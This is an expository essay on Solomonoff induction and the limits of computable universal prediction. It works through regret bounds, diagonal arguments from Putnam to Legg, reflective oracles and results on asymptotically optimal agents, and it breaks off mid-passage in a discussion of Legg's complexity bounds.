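# What universal prediction loses when its hypotheses are limited in running time

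## What does universal prediction promise, and on what does the promise rest?

Universal prediction is the part of mathematical learning theory that studies forecasting rules meant to work on data from any source. Its central construction is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the data arise, gives shorter programs more weight, and, as data come in, shifts weight toward the programs that forecast well. If some program generates the data, the number of errors the predictor makes is at most roughly the length of that program in bits.

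No computer can carry out universal prediction exactly. Working versions restrict it, most often by limiting how long each hypothesis may run. What they lose depends on what the unrestricted version guarantees and why that guarantee holds.

In the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) warned readers to expect few rigorous results. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, made the framework precise around 1970. Solomonoff's proof that the predictor converges came in 1978.

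### Sequences, programs and complexity

The data are an endless sequence of 0s and 1s that arrive one at a time. A predictor is a rule that takes the symbols seen so far and gives a guess, or probabilities, for the next one. One predictor always guesses 1. Another, Laplace's rule, gives each symbol a probability proportional to one plus its count so far, so after three 1s and no 0s, it gives another 1 a probability of 4/5. Two symbols are enough for the theory because blocks of bits can encode any larger alphabet.

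A program is a finite string of bits fed to a fixed universal machine, an idealised computer that can imitate every other computer. The machine writes its output from left to right and never erases. A sequence is computable if some program prints it, symbol after symbol, without end. The sequence 010101… is computable, and so are the binary digits of π. Most sequences are not computable, because there are only countably many programs. With probability 1, an endless run of fair coin tosses matches no program's output.

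The Kolmogorov complexity (K) of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An endless row of 1s has a very small K. Ten thousand coin tosses followed by endless 0s will almost certainly have a K of about ten thousand, since the program has to contain the tosses. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff introduced this quantity as an auxiliary concept in his theory of prediction. Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently.

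K depends on the choice of machine, but only up to a constant, because one machine can run a simulator of another (Legg 2018, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*). But Sterkenburg points out that for a given sequence, one can choose two machines that make the difference in K as large as one likes.

### Hypotheses, loss and regret

A hypothesis about the data is a measure, which assigns probabilities to all finite strings consistently. This means that the empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of the strings x0 and x1 add up to the probability of x. The fair-coin measure gives every string of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ. A measure can also be deterministic. For example, the hypothesis "010101…" gives probability 1 to every prefix of that sequence and probability 0 to every other string. Any measure μ can be used as a predictor, since the probability of a 1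 after x is μ(x1)/μ(x).

A semimeasure is looser than a measure, in that the probabilities of x0 and x1 may sum to less than that of x. Suppose, for example, that a machine reads one random bit. If the bit is 0, it prints 0s forever. If the bit is 1, it prints a single 1 and then loops without printing anything more. The strings 0, 00 and 1 each have probability 1/2, but 10 and 11 have probability 0 because the machine prints nothing after the 1.

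Log loss measures prediction error as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to each symbol that occurred, summed over time. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and 1 gives zero. The probabilities given to the successive symbols of a string x multiply to μ(x), so the predictor's total loss on x is −log₂ μ(x), where μ is its measure.

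A predictor's regret against a rival is its total loss minus the rival's total loss on the same sequence. On twenty 1s in a row, the fair-coin predictor loses 20 bits. Laplace's rule gives that string a probability of 1/21 and loses about 4.4 bits, so the fair coin's regret against Laplace's rule is about 15.6 bits.

### The mixture and its one inequality

A mixture is a weighted sum of many hypotheses, used as a single predictor. Take a pool of hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, finite or infinite, and give each a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to at most 1. The mixture is

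ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

Suppose a mixture gives the hypothesis "all 1s" a weight of 1/4 and the fair coin a weight of 3/4. Before any data, the mixture's probability of a 1 is 5/8. After one 1, the probability of another is 7/10, after two it is 11/14, and it approaches 1 as the run continues. The probability rises because weight shifts to "all 1s", which holds 8/11 of the total after three 1s. If a 0 appears, the weight of "all 1s" falls to zero and the mixture predicts like a fair coin from then on.

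How much worse than a member of its pool can a mixture do? Every term in the sum is at least zero, so the whole is at least as large as any one term:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x)

This is dominance: the mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Take −log₂ of both sides, and the inequality becomes

loss of ξ on x ≤ loss of νᵢ on x + log₂(1/wᵢ)

So the mixture's regret against any member of its pool is at most the negative logarithm of that member's weight. Because the proof assumes nothing about x, the bound holds for every string, whatever its length or origin. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) stress in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that an adversary may choose the data. In the pool of two, the mixture's total loss on a run of 1s of any length is less than log₂ 4 = 2 bits. On any string that contains a 0, its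 regret against the fair coin is log₂(4/3), about 0.4 bits.

Suppose a deterministic hypothesis with weight 2⁻²⁰ is correct. Its own loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits in total, however long the sequence is. Suppose also that we always guess the symbol to which the mixture gives the higher probability. When a guess is wrong, the symbol that occurred had a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture lost at least one bit. We therefore make at most 20 wrong guesses in total.

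The bound limits the number of errors but not when they occur. Suppose the data are a million 0s followed by 1s forever, and the pool contains both this sequence and, with a larger weight, "all 0s". After the millionth symbol, the mixture will be almost certain that the next is 0, and it will be wrong. The 20-bit bound still includes the loss from this late error.

### Every program in the pool

The inequality gives no guarantee relative to a hypothesis outside the pool. The obvious remedy is to include every hypothesis a computer could carry out, which leads to Solomonoff's theory.

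The natural pool would be all computable measures. There are countably many, so positive weights that sum to 1 exist. A program can list all programs, but no program can list exactly those that never stall, and a program that stalls does not define a measure. Solomonoff and Levin got round this by admitting the stalling programs too. The pool then consists of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which are the semimeasures that some program can approximate from below, without necessarily bounding the error. The weighted sum over this pool is the universal mixture, M. As Sterkenburg notes, M belongs to its own pool, whereas a mixture over all computable measures cannot be a computable measure.

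M(x) is also the probability that the universal machine's output begins with x when the machine is fed coin tosses instead of a program. This explains the weights, because coin tosses produce a particular program of length L with probability 2⁻ᴸ. If a 20-bit program prints a sequence, M therefore gives every initial segment of that sequence a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰. By the earlier argument, the number of wrong guesses is at most the length of the shortest program for the sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser bound, about 1.4 times the program's length. Interesting programs are thousands of bits long, so the bound for them is thousands of errors.

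### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Much of the world is noisy, and on noisy data nobody can hope for a finite number of errors. The sensible comparison is then with the true probabilities. Let a computable measure μ generate the data at random. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 concerns the gap between the probability that μ gives to a 1 at each step and the probability that the universal mixture gives to it. Square the gap, add the squares over all time, and take the average over the sequences that μ might produce. The result is at most

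½ · K(μ) · ln 2, or about 0.35 K(μ).

Solomonoff states the theorem in this form in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, and it follows from the regret bound in two steps. Let a be the true probability of a 1 at some step and b the mixture's probability. By Pinsker's inequality, the mixture's expected extra loss at that step, in natural-logarithm units, is at least 2(a − b)². The regret bound caps the total extra loss at the negative logarithm of μ's weight, which is K(μ) ln 2 for a weight of 2 to the power −K(μ). Dividing by two shows that the expected sum of (a − b)² over all steps is at most K(μ) ln 2 / 2.

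Suppose μ is a biased coin that takes 100 bits to describe. The expected total of the mixture's squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is below 35. Each step on which the mixture's probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such steps is under 3,500. Because the sum of 1/n diverges, the theorem also rules out a squared error that stays above a fixed multiple of 1/n. Solomonoff concluded that the squared error must shrink faster than 1/n, but the theorem still allows large errors at isolated late steps.

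The theorem still holds when some of its details change. Solomonoff rescaled M into a proper measure before proving the result, and in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* he credits the computer scientist Peter Gács with extending it to the unscaled semimeasure, with a larger constant. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives similar bounds for several other distances between the two sets of probabilities, including the extra log loss. For plain guesses, if the expected number of errors is E for a predictor that knows μ, it is E plus a term of order √E for the universal mixture, according to Leike and Hutter (2015) in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

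### What dominance does, and what simplicity does

In the 2008 paper, Solomonoff wrote that the theorem depends on the existence of a positive constant, independent of x, below which the ratio M(x)/μ(x) never falls. This condition is dominance, and it is stronger than requiring the predictor to give every string some positive probability. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) shows the difference with an example. One machine copies its random input to its output, so it gives every string of length n probability 2⁻ⁿ, as a fair coin does, and learns nothing from the data. A rival machine prints 0s whatever its input. On a string of n zeros, the copying machine gives probability 2⁻ⁿ and the rival gives 1. The ratio between them falls below any positive constant as n grows, and the copying machine's regret is n bits, which has no upper limit.

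The proofs behind Solomonoff induction rely less on Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, than popular accounts usually suggest. Any positive weights produce dominance, and with it a finite regret against every member of the pool. Sterkenburg argues from this that universal dominance explains the predictor's reliability and that it is unclear what simplicity adds. His argument holds for finiteness, but the weights also set the size of the constants that bound the regret, and these matter when data are finite. Since the weights sum to at most 1, no more than 2²⁰ hypotheses, about a million, can have a weight of 2⁻²⁰ or above. Some ordering of hypotheses is therefore unavoidable, and program length on a chosen machine is one such ordering. A rival that exploits background knowledge may come very late in that ordering, and Ebtekar and colleagues concede that the "constants"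 grow large against such specialised methods.

### Three standards of success

Writers on universal prediction use "succeed" in at least three senses, and a result that holds in one sense may fail in another.

The simplest standard for successful prediction is making only finitely many errors. Legg says that a predictor can learn to predict a sequence if every guess is right from some point on, even if nobody can tell when that point has come. This standard suits only deterministic data.

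Convergence of probabilities means that the predictor's probabilities approach the true ones. On a computable sequence, the probability the predictor gives to the symbol that actually comes next tends to 1. On random data, its probabilities converge to μ's with probability 1, so convergence may still fail on a set of sequences to which μ gives probability zero. The universal mixture also satisfies a stronger form, called merging, in which its forecasts come to agree with μ's about the entire infinite future.

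Bounded regret means that, on every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of each hypothesis in its pool by at most a constant. The bound compares the mixture only with those hypotheses, so it holds even when none of them is true.

An endless row of 1s separates the three. The table gives the total loss after a million symbols.

| Predictor | Wrong guesses | Probability of a 1 tends to 1? | Loss after 1,000,000 symbols |
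|---|---|---|---|
| Always puts 0.6 on a 1 | none | no | about 737,000 bits |
| Laplace's rule | at most one, on the opening tie | yes | about 20 bits, and growing without limit |
| Mixture of "all 1s" (weight 1/4) and fair coin (weight 3/4) | none | yes | under 2 bits, for ever |

On a sequence of all 1s, Laplace's rule gives the next 1 a probability that goes to 1, but so slowly that the rule has lost log₂(n + 1) bits after n symbols, so its regret against "all 1s" is unbounded. For a deterministic sequence whose hypothesis is in the pool, bounded regret implies convergence, and convergence implies finitely many errors, but neither converse holds. The universal mixture does better than Laplace's rule on such data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that the probability it gives the correct next symbol falls short of 1 by less than 1/t at all but a vanishing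 fraction of times t.

Sterkenburg considers a stronger guarantee, that the mixture converges on a sequence whenever some predictor in the pool does, but reports that it does not hold. Two universal mixtures built on different machines have bounded regret against each other on every sequence, but on some sequences their predictions do not converge to each other.

### Why no program computes it, and a separate question of speed

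Leike and Hutter describe a way to approximate M(x) from the definition of M. One runs all programs in parallel and adds 2⁻ᴸ to a running total each time a program of length L has printed x. The total climbs toward M(x), but no general method can determine whether a program that has not yet printed x ever will, because such a method would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. The total is therefore a lower bound with an unknown error. Solomonoff compared this with rational approximations to √2, which one can also never finish, and noted that the error can be calculated for √2 but not for M. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, accordingly classes M as enumerable but not estimable.

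Prediction is harder still, because the probability of a 1 after x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). Estimates of both terms rise at unknown rates, so the estimated ratio can move either way. The ratio is only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to it, but there is no general way to determine when they are close. No computable predictor can have M's guarantees, because for any such predictor one can compute a sequence that contradicts its prediction at every step.

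So the predictor must be computable. Requiring its hypotheses to be fast is a separate limit, though discussions of "bounded Solomonoff induction" often conflate the two. A computable predictor may take a century over each symbol, and its pool may contain hypotheses just as slow, provided that each one eventually answers. A time cap, which limits the steps a hypothesis may use as a fixed function of the sequence's length, is much stricter. It makes the mixture computable, because one never has to wait for a stalled program, but it also excludes some computable hypotheses. Suppose the nth symbol of a sequence needs about 2ⁿ steps to work out, and the mixture has a cap of n² steps. The hypothesis that generates the sequence is then not in the pool, so its weight is in effect zero and the regret bound is infinite. A mixture with a cap of 4ⁿ steps is also computable and does contain that hypothesis,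 so the failure comes from the n² cap rather than from the requirement of computability.

Raising the cap on running time does not rule out infinite regret. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that every computable predictor can suffer infinite regret against a rival that runs in about the same time and confidently predicts the opposite. Adding that rival to the mixture makes the mixture slower, and the enlarged mixture has a new rival of the same kind.

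## Can any computable rule learn every computable sequence?

No computable rule can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, one can write a program whose output differs from the predictor's guess at every step, and that output is a computable sequence. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Cantor took the first symbol of the first sequence, the second symbol of the second, and so on down the diagonal, and flipped each one.

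### The proof and a worked case

As before, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses on it. Let p be a computable predictor that returns a 0 or a 1 for every finite string. We can then write a second program that does the following.

1. Run p on the empty string and print the opposite of its guess.
2. Run p on everything printed so far and print the opposite of its guess.
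3. Repeat step 2 for ever.

Every run of p ends, so the second program never gets stuck, and it prints an infinite sequence. This sequence, called the diagonal sequence of p, is computable because a program prints it, and p predicts every symbol in it wrongly.

For example, the rule might be to guess the symbol that has occurred more often so far, and 0 if the counts are equal. On the empty string the counts are equal, so the rule guesses 0 and the program prints 1. Now 1 has occurred more often, so the rule guesses 1 and the program prints 0. The counts are equal again, so the cycle repeats, and the diagonal sequence is 101010…, about the simplest pattern after a constant one.

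A slightly larger rule predicts 101010… without a mistake by continuing the alternation as long as the data match it and guessing the majority otherwise. This rule also has a diagonal sequence. The rule first guesses 1, so the program prints 0, the alternation clause never applies again, and the output is 0110101010…. The rule "guess the opposite of the last symbol, and 0 at the start" learns both of these sequences, but its own diagonal sequence is 1111…, which the original majority rule learns after one mistake.

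No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, although each such sequence has a computable predictor that never errs on it. As Legg notes, that predictor can run the program that generates the sequence and output the next symbol.

The proof assumes only that p is computable and always answers, so it holds however much time or memory p uses and however cleverly p learns from its errors. The proof also implies that no program can produce a complete list of computable sequences. If one could, a predictor could always guess according to the first sequence on the list that agrees with the data so far. Each wrong guess would eliminate at least one entry, so if the true sequence were 500th on the list, the predictor would make at most 499 mistakes. This predictor would be computable and would learn every computable sequence, which the diagonal proof rules out.

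### Putnam against Carnap

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam applied this kind of reasoning to induction. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define a "degree of confirmation", a formula for how probable a body of evidence makes a hypothesis. Sterkenburg reconstructs the dispute in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. Putnam considered an endless row of numbered objects, each of which has some property or lacks it, and set two conditions on Carnap's formula. If the objects follow a computable pattern, the probability that the next object fits the pattern must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. The formula must also be usable, meaning that for any computable pattern and any starting point, one can compute some number of further confirming cases that would raise the probability of the next one above 1/2. Putnam proved that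 no formula meets both conditions.

The second condition is weaker than computability, which made Putnam's proof more involved than the one above. Later writers usually require computability instead and get the short proof. In a radio lecture the same year, Putnam concluded that there can be no "cleverest possible" learning machine. He also thought the opposite view absurd, since it would mean that "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)".

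Carnap answered that his published systems did not assume that the objects come in any order. He added that he would take account of only laws of finite span, in which the chance of each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's example was a row in which the prime-numbered places are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Putnam thought scientists could establish the prime-number pattern if it held, so a formula that cannot do so fails to describe how they reason.

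Carnap's restriction avoids the diagonal proof. If the last k symbols determine the next one, the sequence must eventually enter a cycle of length at most 2ᵏ. A program can list all sequences that end in a cycle, and a predictor that follows the first one on the list that fits the data will learn every one of them. The diagonal sequence of this predictor is computable but never settles into a cycle, so it is not among the sequences the predictor is meant to learn. However, the predictor never stops making mistakes on the sequence that marks the primes.

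Putnam believed that only formulas like Carnap's had this problem. He argued that the hypothetico-deductive method meets both conditions. It keeps hypotheses in the order in which scientists propose them and predicts with the first that fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method will come to accept it and never drop it. Sterkenburg, following earlier work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, objects that this depends on where the hypotheses come from. If a program generates them, the whole method is computable and the diagonal proof applies to it. If they come from outside, say from the creative intuition of scientists, then a Bayesian mixture could use the same hypotheses and do just as well. Putnam's comparison therefore fails, but the diagonal proof still shows that no method can meet both conditions.

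Computer scientists reached the same conclusion through learning theory. Mark Gold studied identification in the limit, where a learner must eventually be right but need not know when it is. Jānis Bārzdiņš studied the version in which the learner must guess the next value of a sequence, and Lenore and Manuel Blum developed the theory further in 1975. Legg took his definition of learning to predict from this work. His 2006 lemma is the diagonal proof given above, with the added result that the diagonal sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor.

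### Probabilities instead of guesses

A small change to the diagonal construction makes it work against computable predictors that give probabilities. At each step, the diagonal program prints the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or 1 if the two are equally likely. Every symbol that occurs then has a predicted probability of at most 1/2, so the predictor loses at least one bit per symbol. A predictor that runs the diagonal program loses nothing, so the original predictor's regret against it is at least n bits after n symbols. Dominance would keep that regret below a constant, so no computable predictor dominates all computable measures. Leike and Hutter use this argument to show that the universal mixture M is not computable.

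The earlier mixture, with weight 1/4 on "all 1s" and 3/4 on the fair coin, gives a 1 probability 5/8 as the first symbol, so the diagonal program prints 0. This eliminates "all 1s", and the mixture predicts like a fair coin from then on. The two symbols are now always tied, and the program prints 1 each time, so the diagonal sequence is 0111…. After a million symbols the mixture has lost just over a million bits, although every symbol after the first was a 1.

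A program can compute a probability to any accuracy and still be unable to tell whether it is exactly 1/2, so Legg has the diagonal program use an estimate. If the estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, the symbol the program picks never has a probability above 0.51, and the predictor loses at least 0.97 bits each time. The same method works against a predictor that chooses its guesses at random. The diagonal program computes how likely each guess is and prints the less likely symbol, so on average the predictor is right no more than about half the time, the same as blind guessing.

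Statisticians ran into this obstacle in 1985 in a discussion of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A stricter version also requires the forecasts to match the frequencies on any set of days that a computable rule can select in advance. David Oakes argued that no forecasting system can be calibrated on every sequence. In "The impossibility of inductive inference", a published comment on Oakes's paper, A. P. Dawid concluded that there is no universal algorithm for induction.

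To construct a sequence on which a given forecasting rule is miscalibrated, let the event happen on exactly those days when the forecast is 1/2 or lower. At least one of the two kinds of day must occur infinitely often, and on those days the forecasts are off by at least 1/2 on average. Against Laplace's rule this again produces 101010…, with forecasts of 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. On odd days the forecast is 1/2 and the event always happens, while on even days the forecast is a little higher and the event never happens. The overall averages don't show this error, because the forecasts are close to 1/2 and the event happens on half the days. The construction depends on the sequence reacting to the forecast, and forecasters who randomise can achieve calibration if the sequence cannot react to their actual draws.

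Mark Schervish, commenting on another paper by Dawid that year, remarked that Nature, as far as he knew, was not bound by the computability restrictions of statisticians. His remark is an objection to defending universal prediction by assuming that the world is computable. Sterkenburg draws from it a different standard, under which the predictor need only do about as well as any computable method, whatever the data. The diagonal proof shows that no computable predictor can meet this standard either, because the program that prints the diagonal sequence is itself a computable method that predicts it perfectly.

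### A class that contains its own mixture

M learns every computable sequence, and the diagonal proof does not apply to it because M is not computable. Perhaps requiring a method to be computable is slightly too strict, and a slightly looser requirement would allow a universal method.

The idea has a precedent in the theory of computable functions. Suppose a program could list all computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that give an answer for every whole number. Then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always give an answer, yet it would differ from every function on the list. So no program can produce such a list. A program can list all computable functions if we also include those that give no answer for some inputs, because it then only has to list all programs. The new list can include g without contradiction, because if g is in 12th place, g(12) has no value.

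Levin's semimeasures serve the same purpose for probabilities. M, the weighted sum of the whole list, is also lower semicomputable, so it is itself on the list. If the list contained every prediction method, M would be as good as any of them, up to a constant. Sterkenburg treats this as the only promising way around Putnam's argument.

A predictor needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which is only limit-computable. A program that can compute a measure can also compute its ratios, but being able to approximate M from below is not enough to approximate the ratios from below.

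| Standard | What a program can supply | Does M(x) meet it? | Does M(x1)/M(x) meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | the value, to any accuracy requested | no | no |
| Lower semicomputable | lower bounds that rise to the value, with unknown error | yes | no |
| Limit-computable | estimates that settle on the value but may move either way first | yes | yes |

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approximate M's probability of a next 1 from below, which is the "no" in the middle row. Sterkenburg has a shorter proof by contradiction. Suppose such a program exists. M learns the all-1s sequence, so after enough 1s its probability of another 1 is above 1/2. We can therefore run the program on the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on in parallel until its lower bound for one of them exceeds 1/2, then print that string followed by a 0. The printed symbols followed by 1s forever are also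 a computable sequence, which M learns, so the same search finds a second block of 1s to print, followed by another 0. Repeating this gives a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, and M gives 1 a probability above 1/2 before each of them. M therefore fails to learn this sequence, which contradicts the fact that M learns every computable sequence.

The construction uses blocks because a program that tried to print the less likely symbol at every step might wait forever. Lower bounds can show that a probability is above 1/2, but never that it is at most 1/2. The block construction waits only for events that are certain to happen. This is essentially Putnam's original 1963 proof, whose second condition required only the ability to compute when enough confirming cases have come in.

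Leike and Hutter's own proof uses the fact that, on some sequences where every second symbol repeats the one before it, M's probability for the repeated symbol does not tend to 1. This does not contradict M's guarantee, because the rest of such a sequence is not computable. If M's predictions were lower semicomputable, one could define a semimeasure that copies M on the odd positions and gives probability 1 to each repeat. This semimeasure would belong to M's pool, so M's total loss on the repeats would stay bounded, and therefore its probability for them would tend to 1. That contradicts the fact above, so M's predictions are not lower semicomputable.

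The block proof does not work against limit-computable predictions, because the program might print its 0 when an estimate is above 1/2 even though that estimate may later fall below 1/2.

### Why a higher level of computability does not help

If we accept every limit-computable predictor as a method, M is not the best of them. Its diagonal sequence is limit-computable, so some limit-computable predictor guesses every symbol of it correctly, while M loses at least one bit per symbol. The same argument rules out every other limit-computable predictor.

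A limit-computable predictor is one that a program could compute with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. If both the predictor and the diagonal program have this oracle, the original proof works unchanged. A stronger oracle could determine whether programs equipped with the first oracle stop, and repeating this step without end gives the arithmetical hierarchy. Sterkenburg observes that the two diagonal proofs together cover every level. The opposite-symbol proof covers predictors that are computable with that level's oracle, and the block proof covers those that a program with the oracle can approximate from below.

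Removing the programs that stall from M doesn't help either. Leike and Hutter show that, for at least one universal machine, the resulting mixture is not even limit-computable. Rescaling M into a measure, as Solomonoff did, keeps it limit-computable.

### When to stop the approximation

A program's estimates of M's predictions converge, but each prediction is due before the next symbol arrives. Anyone who predicts with M must therefore stop the approximation at some point and use the current estimate, and Sterkenburg asks how they should decide when to stop.

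Suppose people approximating M decide when to stop by a rule that a program could also follow, such as "stop once the estimate has moved by less than 1% over the last million steps". Because the estimates settle, this condition is always met eventually. M combined with the stopping rule is then a computable predictor, so it has a diagonal sequence like any other. M itself would eventually learn that sequence, but the stopped version never does. Waiting longer, or for a time that grows with the length of the data, only changes which sequence the stopped version fails to learn. If people instead decide when to stop by a process that no program could reproduce, the predictor may still be universal, but computation alone no longer produces its predictions.

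Defenders of M can grant all this and still say that it is the best available compromise. It learns every computable sequence, and although its predictions are not computable, they are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary machine can produce a series of approximations that converges to them. Leike and Hutter's view of ideals supports this defence. They consider an ideal useless if an ordinary machine cannot approximate it, so they think it should be at least limit-computable.

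Sterkenburg replies that one could just as well say that M fails twice, since it falls short of being a usable method and its pool of semimeasures is wider than any natural class of sources or rivals. More importantly, he argues, if Putnam's conditions are requirements, coming close is not enough, and we should conclude that there is no universal prediction method. I think he is clearly right that no such method exists, because the theorem shows that no method can meet all of Putnam's conditions.

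M is limit-computable, meaning that a program can compute approximations that converge to it. This is still some reason to study M rather than tidier uncomputable mixtures that no program can approximate in this way.

### Oracles that answer at random

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to keep the diagonal program in the class and let an oracle answer randomly in some cases. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that answers questions of the form "does machine A output 1 with probability above p?", where A may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. A diagonal machine can ask whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2 and then do the opposite. If the oracle always said yes, the machine would output 0, and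 if it always said no, the machine would output 1, so both answers would be false. If the oracle says yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where either answer is allowed. If the machine asked about 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to say yes 70% of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can answer consistently about all such machines.

A machine with this oracle can find the probabilities of other machines in the class by querying different values of p. It can therefore compute a mixture of the whole class, and this mixture is itself in the class. Suppose a machine D is designed to defeat the mixture by always printing the symbol to which the mixture gives the lower probability. D is one of the mixture's hypotheses, so the regret bound against D holds, and D gains weight as its output is observed. Once D has more than half the weight,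 the only consistent outcome is that the mixture gives each symbol a probability of exactly 1/2 and D chooses at random.

The oracle, however, is not computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses limit-computable versions, so the resulting strategies are limit-computable, like M's predictions. There are also many such oracles, and the predictions depend on which one is used. The construction is consistent with the failure at every level of the hierarchy, because the machines with the oracle are only some of the limit-computable predictors. A limit-computable procedure outside the class can break the ties in a fixed way and so produce a sequence that the mixture fails to predict. Within the class, the machines can have accurate beliefs about one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and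 colleagues, 2025) uses the construction for agents whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents like themselves. Anyone who has to stop the approximation early must still choose a stopping rule.

### Agents that act

Unlike a predictor, an agent affects what it observes next. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) considers an agent that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment may be any deterministic computable function of the history, and later rewards count for less according to a fixed discount. A policy is called weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its shortfall from the best possible policy, averaged over time, tends to zero. Such a policy may keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time they take up tends to zero.

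No computable policy meets this standard. For any computable policy, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because it only has to run the policy. The policy receives 0 in every round, while the best possible policy always receives 1.

Giving up computability is enough for prediction, since M then succeeds, but it is not always enough for acting. Lattimore and Hutter show that for any computable discount, no policy, computable or not, can make the shortfall tend to zero in every environment. Such a policy would eventually have to stop trying long runs of an apparently bad action, and a large reward may come only after such a run. If the discount makes the agent look further ahead in proportion to its age, no policy can achieve even weak asymptotic optimality. Under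 ordinary geometric discounting, an uncomputable policy does achieve it. This policy acts as if the true environment were the first one in a list that fits the history, and it explores at random in bursts that become longer and rarer. Leike and Hutter later gave a limit-computable agent that is also weakly asymptotically optimal.

Lattimore and Hutter think their negative result is less damaging than it looks. They leave open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could succeed, though they doubt it. The probabilistic diagonal construction rules out success for a policy that tosses fresh coins in each round. If the environment gives a reward of 1 for whichever of two actions the policy is less likely to take, the policy receives at most about half of the available reward. Lattimore and Hutter also argue that the environment in their proof is about as complex as the policy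 and is built only to defeat it, and that the world does not in general seem to be adversarial in this way. They make an exception for environments that contain another learner, where each side might have to keep becoming more complex than the other.

The impossibility result concerns the class of all computable environments. If a program can list the environments in a smaller class, the exploring policy needs only that list and a source of random numbers. One such class, already quite large, consists of the environments with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards. A program can list these environments for the same reason that it can list the sequences that end in a cycle.

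## How complex must a general predictor be?

No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, so any computable predictor is limited to a smaller class. A natural choice is the class of sequences that short programs print. In his 2006 paper, Legg considers, for a given n, every sequence whose Kolmogorov complexity K is at most n, meaning that some program of at most n bits prints it. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ such programs, so the class is finite, and some computable predictor learns all of it. Legg asks how long such a predictor's program has to be.

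A predictor that learns every sequence with Kolmogorov complexity at most n must itself have a complexity of about n bits. A predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses, so padding its code does not raise it. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and his bounds hold up to a constant that depends only on the choice of universal machine.

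### Simple predictors and complicated sequences

One simple predictor can learn sequences of arbitrarily high complexity (Legg's Lemma 3.2), so n bits looks like far too many at first. The rule "always guess 0" takes only a few bits, and it learns every sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, whatever comes before the run. For example, a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless 0s has a K of about a million, but the rule makes about 500,000 mistakes on it and then no more. The number of tosses can be as large as we like, so there is no limit on the complexity of the sequences the rule learns.

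That sequence is complicated only at the start, but a short program can also learn a sequence that stays complicated, such as the same block of a million random tosses repeated forever. The program finds the shortest block whose repetition matches the data so far and predicts that the repetition will continue. It does badly on the first million symbols and stops making mistakes soon after the second copy begins.

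These examples might suggest that a short, clever predictor could cover a very high level. Theorem 4.3 rules this out.

### Why a short predictor cannot cover a high level

The proof uses the predictor's diagonal sequence. The K of this sequence is at most the predictor's complexity plus a constant c, the length of the code that flips each guess. The predictor does not learn this sequence, so if it covers level n, the sequence's K must be greater than n. The predictor's complexity is then greater than n − c.

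Suppose the flipping code takes 100 bits. A 900-bit predictor then has a diagonal sequence with a K of at most 1,000, so it cannot learn every sequence up to that complexity. It may still learn some sequences with a K of a billion.

The theorem is about the worst case. A predictor fails to cover level 1,000 if it misses a single sequence there, and the proof gives no estimate of how many it misses. Legg also points out that the argument works for measures of complexity that count running time or memory, as long as flipping one bit adds little complexity.

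### The number that makes coverage possible

Legg's Lemma 4.2 shows that the lower bound is nearly exact, because n bits plus a term of order log n are enough. The predictor cannot simply run every program of at most n bits and follow one that fits the data, because some of these programs stall after printing a few symbols and it would wait for them forever.

Legg's predictor avoids this problem by containing h, the number of these programs that print forever. After k symbols of data, it predicts the next symbol as follows.

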